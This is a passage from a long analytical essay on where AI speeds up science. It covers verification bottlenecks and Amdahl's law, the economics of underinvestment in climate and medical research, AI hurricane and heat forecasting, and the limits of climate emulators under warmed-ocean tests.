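This checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, almost nine in ten spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. Codreanu told Gamble that in computer science or mathematics, checking means reviewing code or a proof, but in the life sciences it means testing in a laboratory. He doesn't expect this work to disappear as models improve, because replication,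 clinical testing and expert judgement are central to how science works.

Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, so the sample may contain too many frequent AI users. The scientists also estimated their own time savings, which people don't always do well. The answers can't show that AI moved the bottleneck, since a laboratory might have lost a technician in the same two years. Google, which co-produced the study, sells AI, so it has more reason to welcome the finding about saved hours than the one about backlogs. The survey is decent evidence that many scientists who use AI now feel held up by later stages, but the exact percentages may not apply to scientists in general.

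### What one slow step does to the whole

A short formula shows why a slow stage matters so much. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and AI can speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*. That share now takes *p*/*s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*. The project as a whole therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Speeding up one part of a project has a limited effect on the total time, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If reading, analysis and writing make up 40% of the work in a biology project, and AI makes all of that ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its original time, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the 40% instantly, the speedup would be only about 1.7 times, because the other 60% would take as long as before.

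| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project if that share becomes 10 times faster | Whole project if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast |
| 70% | 2.7 times as fast | 3.3 times as fast |
| 95% | 6.9 times as fast | 20 times as fast |

A project in pure mathematics might be near the bottom of the table and one in field ecology near the top, although the percentages are only illustrations. In the biology project, experiments take up 94% of the time that remains after the tenfold improvement, so speeding them up would help most. Making the AI infinitely fast would add almost nothing, but doubling the speed of the experiments would cut the duration to 0.34 of the original, making the project 2.9 times as fast as it was originally.

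The seven hours saved in the survey fit this pattern. A scientist who does 40 hours' work in 33 is about 1.2 times as fast. AI could produce that speedup by doing about a fifth of the work ten times as fast, or about a third of it twice as fast.

Anthropic's economists have estimated larger effects for some fields. In their model, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. If AI automated every step that isn't physical, output in those fields could rise by a factor of 15 or 16 at most. In the formula above, that limit would mean AI could take over all but 6% or 7% of the work. The economists present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts.

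The formula assumes that the project still needs the same experiments, but AI might make some of them unnecessary. A biologist who can look up a predicted protein structure may not need to spend months determining it in the laboratory. An agent that reliably chose the most informative experiment could also save laboratory time by avoiding those that lead nowhere. In the biology example, halving the number of experiments has the same effect as doubling their speed. The poor scores for choosing experiments in *LabBench* therefore matter more than the respectable ones for interpreting them, and better choices could considerably change the outlook for laboratory science.

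### Whether laboratories can catch up

One reply is that the time verification takes can be reduced. In an automated laboratory, robots prepare samples and take measurements, and software can use the results to choose the next experiment. It can work through the night and run many tests at once. If the laboratory in the earlier example could run 10,000 experiments at a time instead of 100, a million attempts would take under four years instead of more than 380.

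The experiments themselves would still take two weeks because, as Reilly and colleagues point out, cells grow and respond at their own pace, and a robot can't speed them up. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that robots can so far handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. He also said that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Hall adds that robots handling real materials raise safety questions that software doesn't.

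But a model doesn't always need a million experiments. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a method for molecular cloning, a common way of copying a piece of DNA. The model suggested changes, received the results and revised its suggestions over several rounds, and came up with a new mechanism. It had learned most of what it needed before the experiments began, so a few rounds of testing were enough to be useful. OpenAI had chosen a simple experimental system, and the approach would be harder with experiments that take months or give ambiguous results.

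Simulation can also make answers easier to check. OpenAI generated artificial datasets for 129 problems in GeneBench-Pro. Because its researchers had written the process that produced the data, they knew the right answers and could grade models automatically. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, or 31.5% with extra computing, whereas GPT-5 had scored below 5% when OpenAI began work on the benchmark's predecessor. In June, OpenAI thought models might master GeneBench-Pro by the end of the year. Developers could use the same technique to produce training exercises, so models may soon improve quickly at analyzing biological data, as they have at software.

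A simulator contains only what its builders know or assume, though. A model could become excellent at finding the patterns that programmers put into artificial genomes, yet be unable to detect whether real genomes contain them. Hall also reports that more complex experiments need more complex simulations, and that data for training these simulations are hard to find. Simulation works best where scientists already understand the rules well, as in much of physics, and helps less where they are still trying to discover them.

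The reply is strongest for chemistry, quick tests on cells and data analysis, where the gap with mathematics may narrow within a few years. It is much weaker for animal studies and most of ecology, where the events researchers measure occur outdoors and may happen only once a year.

### Choosing the problem

Even if experiments were cheaper, another difficulty might remain. In *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) divide research into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". The easy problem is solving a task that scientists have already specified, with a clear goal and plenty of data, as with AlphaFold. The hard problem is coming up with the task. They argue that this requires scientists to keep revising their concepts without knowing exactly what would count as a good revision, and that AI at the time couldn't do it.

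The results of autumn 2026 are consistent with that view. Riemann posed his problem in 1859, and von Hippel set the nine-loop challenge. Even during the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge decided where Claude should look, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. He started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas, though he says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

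*Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how a physicist let Claude look for problems that suited its abilities, which led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in many sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first these connections were often correct but of little scientific interest. Schwartz had to work with specialists to direct the toolkit toward questions they cared about.

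Other evidence makes the division look less sharp. In their study of ChatGPT, Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask the model to propose what to investigate, but when working out a specific research question, they more often supply the idea themselves and ask the model to refine or assess it. In Codreanu's survey, 41% of the scientists reported a growing backlog of hypotheses, which suggests that many laboratories aren't short of things to test. The survey didn't measure how good those hypotheses were, but Codreanu told Gamble that many seemed worth considering.

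These laboratories lack a reliable way to decide which hypothesis deserves an expensive test. This is again a problem of checking, because it can take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and no program can immediately score the question for a model. Battleday and Gershman also mean the more ambitious task of inventing new concepts, and a long list of hypotheses within an existing theory isn't evidence that AI can do that. For now, a proposal to apply AI to ecology should include paid time for ecologists to choose the questions.

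## Telling underinvestment from lack of readiness

A science that gets little AI effort may already be getting as much as it can use. Some sciences have slow experiments and little archived data, so more chips would do little for them. Others could use far more AI effort, but the people who control the chips wouldn't make money from it. Both kinds have few models, few projects and little money, so they look alike from outside.

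Economists distinguish underinvestment from lack of readiness by asking about the return on the next unit of effort, such as a month's work by a small team with the computing it needs. The private return is the value to the investor, and the social return is the value to everyone, including the investor. A field suffers from underinvestment if the next unit would bring a higher social return there than where people now spend it. An important subject doesn't necessarily meet this test. Climate change could be the world's most serious problem, but the next unit of AI effort might still do more good elsewhere if climate scientists had no good use for it.

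### A worked example

Suppose the next unit of effort in software returns 3 to the investor and 3.5 to society, because customers pay a little less than the software is worth to them. In climate science, the same effort returns only 0.5 to the investor. A company will choose software. Society loses by that choice if the effort would have returned more than 3.5 to society in climate science, but the company has no reason to work out that return.

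| Where the unit goes | Return to the investor | Return to society | Effect on society of moving the unit from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3 | 3.5 | None |
| Climate science, if it can use the effort | 0.5 | 4 | Gain of 0.5 |
| Climate science, if it isn't ready | 0.5 | 1 | Loss of 2.5 |

The company puts nothing into climate science in either case, so a funder can't tell which case is true from the size of the current effort. Even if the social return is 4 rather than 1, society gains only 0.5 from moving the unit to climate science, while the investor loses 2.5 and will want compensation. The funder also has to be fairly sure that the return is 4, because the move benefits society on average only if the chance of that is above 83%.

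Returns also fall as effort grows, because people usually take the best opportunities first. A field may deserve twice its present effort but not ten times as much.

A science described as "not ready" for AI is usually unready for only one kind of effort. In a science with few measurements, paying crews to take more might return four times as much as adding training compute. Because AI effort includes data work, a science can be unready for more compute and still have far too little invested in its data.

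### Why investors may get less than society does

One reason for underinvestment is that others can use knowledge without paying for it. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives the example of a trial to test whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No company would pay for the trial, because anyone could follow the advice for free. The paper cites earlier estimates that drug companies capture between 2% and 20% of the social value of their inventions.

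Investors rank fields wrongly when the share of the social return they capture differs from one field to another. If they captured 10% everywhere, they would invest too little in total but would still rank the fields correctly. In the example, the software investor captures 86% of the social return, while the climate investor captures 12.5% if climate science is ready.

Carbon and nature often have no price. A company that uses AI to cut a cement plant's fuel use can charge for the fuel it saves, but not for the avoided emissions unless someone puts a price on them. A better map of where a rare frog breeds may be worth a lot to people who want the frog to survive, but the landowner can't sell that value. Sometimes there is no buyer, because the people who would benefit are poor or not yet born, or because the agency that would use the result has no budget for it. Some results take so long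 that investors give up on them.

Public funders exist partly to fill these gaps, and governments and universities supplied all the Earth science datasets in Stanford's survey. A low private return is therefore not enough to show underinvestment, since public money may already have made up the difference. Public money is less likely to have done so for AI research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how the centre of AI research has moved from universities to private laboratories, which have the data, computing and engineers. Private returns now have more influence on what AI researchers work on.

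### What cancer trials show

The best evidence that investors neglect scientifically ready research comes from medicine. Companies usually patent a drug before testing it on patients, and a US patent lasts 20 years, so each year of trials leaves them one less year of exclusive sales. A cancer trial normally has to show that patients live longer, which takes a few years for patients who are close to death and much longer for those with good prospects. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company funded a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread. The National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients with early cancer.

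Their model compares the period of exclusive sales with the drug's whole useful life, giving less weight to years further in the future. If companies are as patient as society, the investor's share of that life is

1 − *δ*^(*T* − *t*),

where *T* is the length of the patent, *t* is the number of years before the drug reaches the market, and *δ* is the weight of each year relative to the one before. With a 20-year patent and a *δ* of 0.95, the share is 58% for a three-year trial and about 10% for an 18-year trial. After 20 years it is zero. If companies are less patient than society, the share is lower still. Society also prefers quick results, but delay reduces the company's return faster than society's.

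The researchers counted nearly 12,000 trials from 1973 to 2011 for cancers that had spread, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%. They counted about 6,000 for localized cancers, which had a survival rate of about 70%, and about 500 for prevention.

Those counts alone could mean that early cancers are harder to treat or offer fewer promising ideas, and the same problem arises in judging climate science. Budish and colleagues tested this with leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept blood-cell counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works, so a trial doesn't have to wait for deaths. If a shortage of scientific ideas explained the pattern, blood cancers should show it too, but they don't. Blood cancers also don't seem to be simply easier to study. Among patients with poor survival, for whom using these measures saves little time, blood cancers had about as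 many trials as other cancers.

They also compared public with private funders. When the five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and private trials fell by roughly a further 4.4%. Society also has good reason to prefer faster projects, so the evidence of a distortion is the extra fall in private trials. This comparison is rougher than the one with blood cancers because about half of the trials had no recorded sponsor.

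Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays. They compared the actual trials with shorter ones. Some of the loss would remain even if companies cared only about the public good, because delay is a disadvantage for everyone.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a later study of cancer trials, presents its data as contradicting this result. It found that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and three of those four have high survival rates even at stage III. But all four are also very common, so treatments for them have many potential customers. Budish and colleagues accounted for the number of patients and still found the pattern when they compared stages of the same cancer, so the contradiction seems weak.

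Cancer is one of the best-funded areas of medicine. According to *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, it accounted for about half of all pharmaceutical trials in 2017. Yet there was still a shortage of research on cancer prevention, which is a reason to judge AI effort by topic rather than by whole sciences.

How far the cancer result applies to climate or ecology depends on why the companies underinvested. Research in those sciences involves long delays and findings that are hard to verify, but patents matter much less to a company choosing what to train an AI model on. We can learn a good deal about AI from the result if companies are simply impatient, but little if expiring patents explain most of it. Budish and colleagues couldn't tell which mattered more.

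### Clean and dirty technology

Research can also keep going in the wrong direction because earlier research went that way. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy in which researchers can improve either a clean or a dirty way of producing the same things. Dirty technology starts ahead, so improving it is more profitable, and each improvement widens its lead. If clean technology is a good enough substitute, the best policy redirects research toward it immediately, and this needn't reduce long-run economic growth.

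The car industry fits the model reasonably well. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) examines patents across 80 countries for clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and for dirty ones, meaning combustion engines. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Firms also tended to keep patenting the kind of technology they had patented before. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews the wider research and finds ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices.

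A field may look unready because few people have worked on it. Early work there may produce little itself but make later work much more productive, and a fair comparison has to include those later gains. But someone could make this argument for any neglected field, so anyone who relies on it should be able to name what the early work would make possible.

The model also fits clean engines better than it fits climate science. Redirecting research sacrifices so little in the model because an electric car can replace a petrol car. Better knowledge of cloud formation can't replace accounting software, so moving effort from the software to cloud research means giving up improvements in the software.

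In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu estimated how far markets stray from the best direction for innovation. He used data from earlier studies to estimate how strongly research responds to incentives and to past research, then combined the results with rough figures for profit margins and social harm. In health care, the best ratio of curative to preventive technology was an estimated 43% to 45% of the market's ratio. Correcting the imbalance would be worth about 5% or 6% of health care consumption.

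For cars, the answer depended on whose losses he counted. When he counted only the damage that carbon does to the United States, the best ratio of dirty to clean technology was 44% of the market's ratio using five-year periods, or 57% using ten-year periods. When he counted damage to the whole world, the best ratio was close to zero, meaning that research on fossil-fuel technology should practically stop. A national ministry and a global charity could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same evidence.

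Acemoglu presents the figures as suggestive and asks readers to treat them with caution. He limits his argument to distortions that an outsider can measure, such as pollution and profit margins, because correcting those doesn't require officials to guess which technology will succeed. He thinks researchers may also crowd into a topic because it is exciting, and he suspects this has happened in AI, but he considers it harder to determine objectively whether such enthusiasm is a fad.

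### Races toward easy projects

Competition can misdirect research even when there is no pollution. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, show in a theoretical model that firms race for easy but less valuable projects, and that when they take on difficult ones, they favour those whose value they can keep.

Suppose two firms can each take on one project this year. A quick project is worth 4 to society, and whoever finishes first collects all of it. A slow project is worth 10 to society, but its inventor would collect only 1.5. If both firms race for the quick project with equal chances, each can expect 2, so neither has a reason to switch to the slow one. Society then gets 4, but it would get 14 if each firm took a different project.

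This looks a lot like AI companies competing on the same programming benchmarks while neglecting a slower problem in ecology, but the resemblance isn't evidence, and Bryan and Lemus didn't study AI. Their result also suggests that the problem is hard to correct, because a policy has to take account of the inventions that firms could have made but didn't, and funders know least about those. In a version of the abstract quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they write that common policies such as patents and prizes may leave society worse off than no policy.

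In the model in *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021), competitive markets put too many resources into the areas with the highest returns, and researchers tackle good problems too soon. Those areas can be valuable to society as well as to investors. Software could therefore be extremely useful and still have too many people working on it, because whether there are too many depends on how much the last of them adds.

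### The case that low effort is right

These arguments explain how a field could get too little AI effort, but none of them shows that climate or biodiversity does. The opposing view is that effort is low where AI can't yet do much, and that a sensible society would allocate it this way.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) give the view a theoretical basis in a book chapter, *AI in Science*, which has the same title as the Google survey. They divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate solution and testing it. A field's productivity is the product of its productivity at each stage. Suppose that AI raises productivity at the design stage from 1 to 3 in two fields, and that the productivities of the other three stages multiply to 10 in the first field and 1 in the second. Output rises from 10 to 30 in the first field but only from 1 to 3 in the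 second, so the same improvement adds ten times as much output in the field where the other stages are more productive.

They expect AI to help most where data are plentiful and there are far too many possible designs to try them all, as in protein research. In their model, better AI also raises output more when a larger share of scientists know how to use it, and training or recruiting such scientists takes time.

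Materials science shows how a field can be ready at one stage and not at the next. An AI model called GNoME assessed more than two million possible crystal structures and identified 380,000 as stable, but chemists still have to make and test them, which is slow and expensive. In another project, researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model that searches for materials able to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the proposed materials would bind the gas well enough, and one wished that the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A member of the team replied that the aim had been to try out more sophisticated techniques, not to identify new materials conclusively. The project had a worthwhile goal and used a large amount of computing, but it didn't produce a material that chemists agreed would work.

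Agrawal and his co-authors don't claim in their chapter that present allocations are right. They discuss a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics they covered shrank by 4.6%. They leave open whether researchers are sensibly moving to problems they can solve or abandoning questions that deserve attention.

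Judgments about readiness also go out of date. In March 2026 the chapter listed mathematics among the fields where AI struggled with the deepest insights. Eight months later, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed independent checks. The outlook for antibiotics has changed too. Chesterman and Loy recall that scientists had discovered twenty new classes by 1962 but only a handful since, and that many people thought the search was commercially unviable and its methods exhausted. AI models that screen millions of molecules have now found compounds that work in entirely new ways. These models provide a new method but don't make the search commercially viable, so a field can become ready and still get too little money.

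The weakest part of an argument for underinvestment is usually the estimate of social return. Economists can put a rough price on a year of life or a tonne of carbon, but it is much harder to value a better understanding of soil fungi, which may lead nowhere or may change farming in thirty years. *Innovations, Innovators and Knowledge Transfer*, a summary of a research project at the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the possible cost of misdirected research at "orders of magnitude" more than the cost of doing too little research overall. If estimates can vary that much, almost anyone proposing a reallocation can probably find one that supports it. But the uncertainty isn't a reason to keep the present allocation either, since the companies that chose it weren't trying to estimate social return.

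### What a proposer should show

"More AI for biodiversity" is too vague to compare with other uses of AI effort, so a proposer should start by naming the unit of effort and its present use, such as two engineers and a year of computing now assigned to a particular coding project. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that autonomous AI scientists will need to judge whether a hypothesis is worth its cost given the alternatives, because ideas are becoming easy to produce while physical tests remain expensive. People who ask for public money should be able to make the same judgment about their proposals.

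To find out why effort on a topic is low, a proposer can adapt the method of the cancer research. Budish and colleagues looked for a group of patients that lacked the suspected obstacle, and a proposer can look for a similar topic with a paying customer or a quick way to check results. Weather forecasting has both, and companies have invested heavily in AI weather models. If a neglected topic has comparable data and methods but no customer, underinvestment is a plausible explanation. If its data are much worse, the comparison suggests a lack of readiness. If public funders avoid the topic as firmly as companies do, the science may also not be ready, although public funders can be impatient too.

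To show that a project is ready, its proposer should specify which records exist, who has permission to use them, how soon anyone could check the model's answers, and which scientists have agreed to work on it. The proposer should also name someone who would act on the result, because a map of threatened wetlands has little social benefit if no planning office will use it.

A range is a more honest estimate of the social return than a single figure. Acemoglu's two results for carbon show why the proposer should state whose benefits the estimate includes. The proposer should also state how low the return could fall before the effort would do more good in its current use, and subtract any benefits that public money or general progress in AI would have produced anyway.

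When the range is too wide to decide, a small trial may be more useful than further argument. Suppose a ministry could move 100 units from software to climate science and thinks social returns of 4 and 1 are equally likely. Moving all 100 at once would reduce social returns by 100 on average, while moving five first would reduce them by 5. If that trial revealed the true return, the ministry would move the other 95 only in the good case, for an average gain of about 24, or 19 after subtracting the trial's average loss. Real trials are rarely so conclusive, and five units may be too few to show the effect of moving 100. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that the impact of research cannot always be estimated in advance, so priorities need regular reassessment. The proposer should therefore say before the trial begins which result would count as failure.

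## Climate: where AI helps and where it is not the constraint

Climate work that uses AI includes forecasting the weather up to two weeks ahead, projecting the climate decades ahead, and cutting emissions. Researchers can check a weather forecast within days but must wait decades to check a climate projection for 2070. Emissions often stay high for reasons that better predictions wouldn't change.

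The case for more AI effort is strongest in climate projection, though projection needs people and training data more than chips. In weather forecasting, the case is good only where existing efforts have left gaps. It is weakest for cutting emissions, although some individual projects look worthwhile.

### How AI learned to forecast the weather

An AI weather model needs a complete record of past weather to learn from, but measurements from stations, balloons, ships and satellites leave large gaps, especially over the oceans and in earlier decades. Scientists fill these gaps with a reanalysis, which they make by running a physics-based weather model over the past and correcting it at each step with the available observations from that time. The best-known reanalysis, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and describes the atmosphere for every hour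 since 1940, on a grid of cells about 31 kilometres across.

Most current AI weather models learn from reanalyses, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. In a simple version of the training, developers give the model the state of the atmosphere at noon on a day in 1994 and have it predict the state at 6 p.m. They compare the prediction with the reanalysis, adjust the model to reduce the error, and repeat. Forty years of hourly records provide about 350,000 starting points. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next starting point, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps.

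A traditional weather model solves the equations that govern the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer. An AI model does most of its computing during training, so it runs much faster afterward. It still depends on traditional models, because one helped to produce the reanalysis data it was trained on.

Weather suits this kind of training because forecasts are easy to check. A five-day forecast can be checked after five days, and nobody has to pay for an experiment because weather services already measure the outcome. Developers can also test a new model in an afternoon on a few years of records held back from training. Few other natural sciences have such a long archive and so many new measurements every day.

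### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricanes are a harder test because large-scale winds steer a storm, but its strength depends on small-scale processes near its core. Forecasters have traditionally used separate models to predict a storm's path and strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), published in Nature in August, describes a single AI model that predicts both. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 past storms.

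DeepMind tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, an improvement that the company says would normally take about a decade. The model uses cells 28 kilometres across. Scientists thought a good forecast of storm strength required much smaller cells, and DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand why this size is enough.

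One 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. DeepMind produced 50 forecasts at a time for each storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. A larger set is more likely to include rare outcomes. If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly strengthening, a set of 50 forecasts will miss that outcome about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50 is about 0.6). A set of 1,000 will almost never miss it, provided the model gives the outcome roughly the right probability.

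The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, publishes its own scores. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, measure track error as the distance between where a forecast put the storm and where it went. They then calculate skill as

100 × (*e*<sub>b</sub> − *e*<sub>f</sub>) / *e*<sub>b</sub>,

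where *e*<sub>f</sub> is the error of the forecast and *e*<sub>b</sub> is the error of a simple baseline, which uses only the storm's recent movement and the habits of past storms. A skill of 72%, which the official Atlantic forecasts reached at two days in 2025, means that the error was 72% smaller than the baseline's.

In the Atlantic that year, DeepMind's model slightly beat the official track forecasts from 12 hours to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it did especially well from two to five days ahead. Its lead has widened in the 2026 season. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that as of September 6, its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the NHC's. On storm strength, it only matched the NHC, and a blend of several models did better.

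The people evaluating the forecasts aren't entirely independent. Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, the former NHC official who supplied Lowry's figures, all co-wrote DeepMind's paper. This is a small worry, because anyone can compare a published forecast with the storm's path. A bigger one is that a season has few storms. The NHC issued only 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, and many were successive forecasts of the same storm.

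Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, fits the general pattern. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a track toward Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the right stretch of coast from the start. DeepMind's model was less accurate than the NHC's blended forecast at predicting the storm's strength.

Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that some of the blends its forecasters consult now include DeepMind's model. He adds that a single model's forecast can change wildly from one run to the next. Lowry notes that forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to smooth out those jumps, because a county can't order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon. Hogsett maintains that over many storms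 the official forecast beats any individual model. Results from the last two seasons no longer support that for storm tracks, but average error doesn't measure everything an emergency manager needs.

Most of the progress in hurricane forecasting also came before AI models, which have sped up improvement that was already fast. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in one-to-three-day track forecasts have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. For almost all of that time, forecasters relied on physics-based models and better observations.

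### Weather that nobody has seen before

AI models learn from past weather, so they might be expected to fail on record-breaking events, and several studies have found that physics-based models still forecast these events better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of those comparisons were unfair because they used AI models that give a single forecast.

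Suppose there is a 90% chance that tomorrow will reach 36°C and a 10% chance that it will reach 44°C. Developers often train a model to minimize its average squared error, and the single forecast that does this is 36.8°C. A model trained this way will almost never forecast 44°C, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A model that produces many forecasts can put 10% of them at 44°C.

Wessel and colleagues compared sets of forecasts and found that the AI models predicted extreme heat over land better than ECMWF's physics-based system in every region and at every forecast range. This held for record heat too, and measurements from weather stations confirmed the result. One possible reason is that a heatwave unprecedented in one place may resemble heatwaves elsewhere in the model's training data. The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth gives this explanation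 for AI forecasts of unprecedented events.

That result covers heat, but AI models have had more difficulty with storm strength. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that the models persistently underestimate how strong tropical storms are. Lowry describes ECMWF's own AI model as worse at this than a simple climatology. When ECMWF's researchers applied their correction to the 2025 season, it cut the error by a factor of three, but so far it works only for single forecasts, not for the large sets that forecasters prefer.

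### Whether weather forecasting needs more AI effort

According to DeepMind, tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people and caused $1.4 trillion in economic losses over the past 50 years, or about 14,000 deaths and $28 billion a year. If warnings based on better forecasts prevented even 1% of the economic losses, they would save $280 million a year.

Weather forecasting already attracts a lot of AI effort. Google, ECMWF and the US National Weather Service all have working AI models, and DeepMind has released its model's code and trained weights for anyone to use. Another global forecasting model would probably add little.

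More effort could still help predict storm strength and explain the forecasts. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told Meszaros that he is uncomfortable relying on a model without knowing why it gets the right answer. More effort could also help countries whose weather services can't yet adapt the free models to local conditions. A small version of DeepMind's model runs on a single chip in a free online notebook, so these services may need rain gauges, radar and trained forecasters more than computing power. Funders shouldn't pay for AI by cutting observations, because every forecast, whether from AI or physics, starts from measurements of the present atmosphere. Brown points out that human specialists also still use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out a storm's current structure.

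### Why a warmer climate is a different problem

A climate projection describes how often certain weather would occur, such as days above 40°C in Paris, if the world emitted a given amount of greenhouse gas, rather than the weather on a given day in 2070. For the news site Carbon Brief, Tandon (2026), in *Experts*, asked ten specialists how they use AI. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office said that weather models succeed where observations are plentiful and results can be evaluated quickly, while useful projections concern climates outside the observational record. William Collins of the University of East Anglia called the lack of data about the future the central challenge.

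Physics-based climate models do better because they rest on laws, such as conservation of energy, that hold at any temperature. But a typical grid cell is far larger than a cloud, so modellers represent clouds and other small processes with approximate rules called parameterisations. These rules cause much of the disagreement between models about how much the world will warm.

Researchers have tried two main ways of using AI in this work. A hybrid model keeps the physical equations for large-scale motion but replaces some of the approximate rules with components trained on data or finer simulations. An emulator is an AI model trained to reproduce the behaviour of a whole physics-based model, or of a reanalysis, with a small fraction of the computing power.

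Emulators, which are AI models trained to copy physics-based climate models, are already useful. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, lists uses that include tuning models, filling in scenarios that nobody has simulated, and running far larger sets of simulations. He says emulators work largely because researchers can compare their results with those of the original model. Comparing two computer models takes days, so researchers avoid the long wait for real-world results. But the comparison only shows that the emulator matches the original, so even a perfect emulator will repeat the original's errors, such as those about clouds.

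Hybrid models have advanced more slowly than Schmidt expected. Many climate models use Fortran, an old programming language, which is awkward to connect to AI components in Python. The AI components also produce nonsense or crash a simulation more often than the rules they replace.

### What happens when the oceans warm

The best test of whether emulators can handle a changed climate is the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), in which several groups run their atmosphere emulators under the same conditions. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) describes the setup. The organisers supply observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, and each emulator simulates the atmosphere's response. The groups train on 1979 to 2014 and test on 2015 to 2024. They then raise all the sea temperatures by 2°C and by 4°C, which creates conditions far outside the emulators'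 training data.

According to Schmidt, the emulators do well in the conditions their developers designed them for, but give very different and mostly unreliable answers when the oceans warm. He attributes the failure to persistence, the tendency of tomorrow's weather to resemble today's. An emulator trained on a reanalysis learns to rely on persistence because it predicts the weather well. When researchers suddenly warm the oceans, the emulator therefore keeps the air too cool, while in a physics-based model the sea heats the air.

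Some emulators poorly reproduce the warming that has already happened. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) compares their temperature trends for 1981 to 2014 with the reanalysis. Most of the emulators were trained on these years. The best match physics-based models on how much the land warmed, but others produce little warming. The emulators also differ from one another two to six times as much as physics-based models do.

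The emulators can also get the right result for the wrong reason. The upper atmosphere has cooled in recent decades, largely because carbon dioxide has increased and ozone has declined. Most of the emulators reproduce that cooling even though they receive no information about either gas.

The organisers left carbon dioxide out because they were worried about overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data instead of learning patterns that hold for new data. Carbon dioxide has risen almost every year since 1979, so an emulator can infer the year from it and learn that later years are warmer. ACE2, a leading emulator, seems to have done something similar. *Benchmarking AIMIP models* finds that ACE2's past warming comes from the carbon dioxide figures, whereas in physics-based models under the same conditions most of the warming comes from the sea surface. *Variable Masking for Climate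 Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that a later version no longer learned the warming trend properly when its developers removed carbon dioxide.

These tests are demanding. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), which describes the project, points out that nobody knows how the climate would actually respond to an ocean 4°C warmer, so researchers can only compare the emulators with physics-based models. An emulator that does badly on these tests may still describe the present climate well, but a government building a sea wall to last until 2100 needs to know about the future climate.

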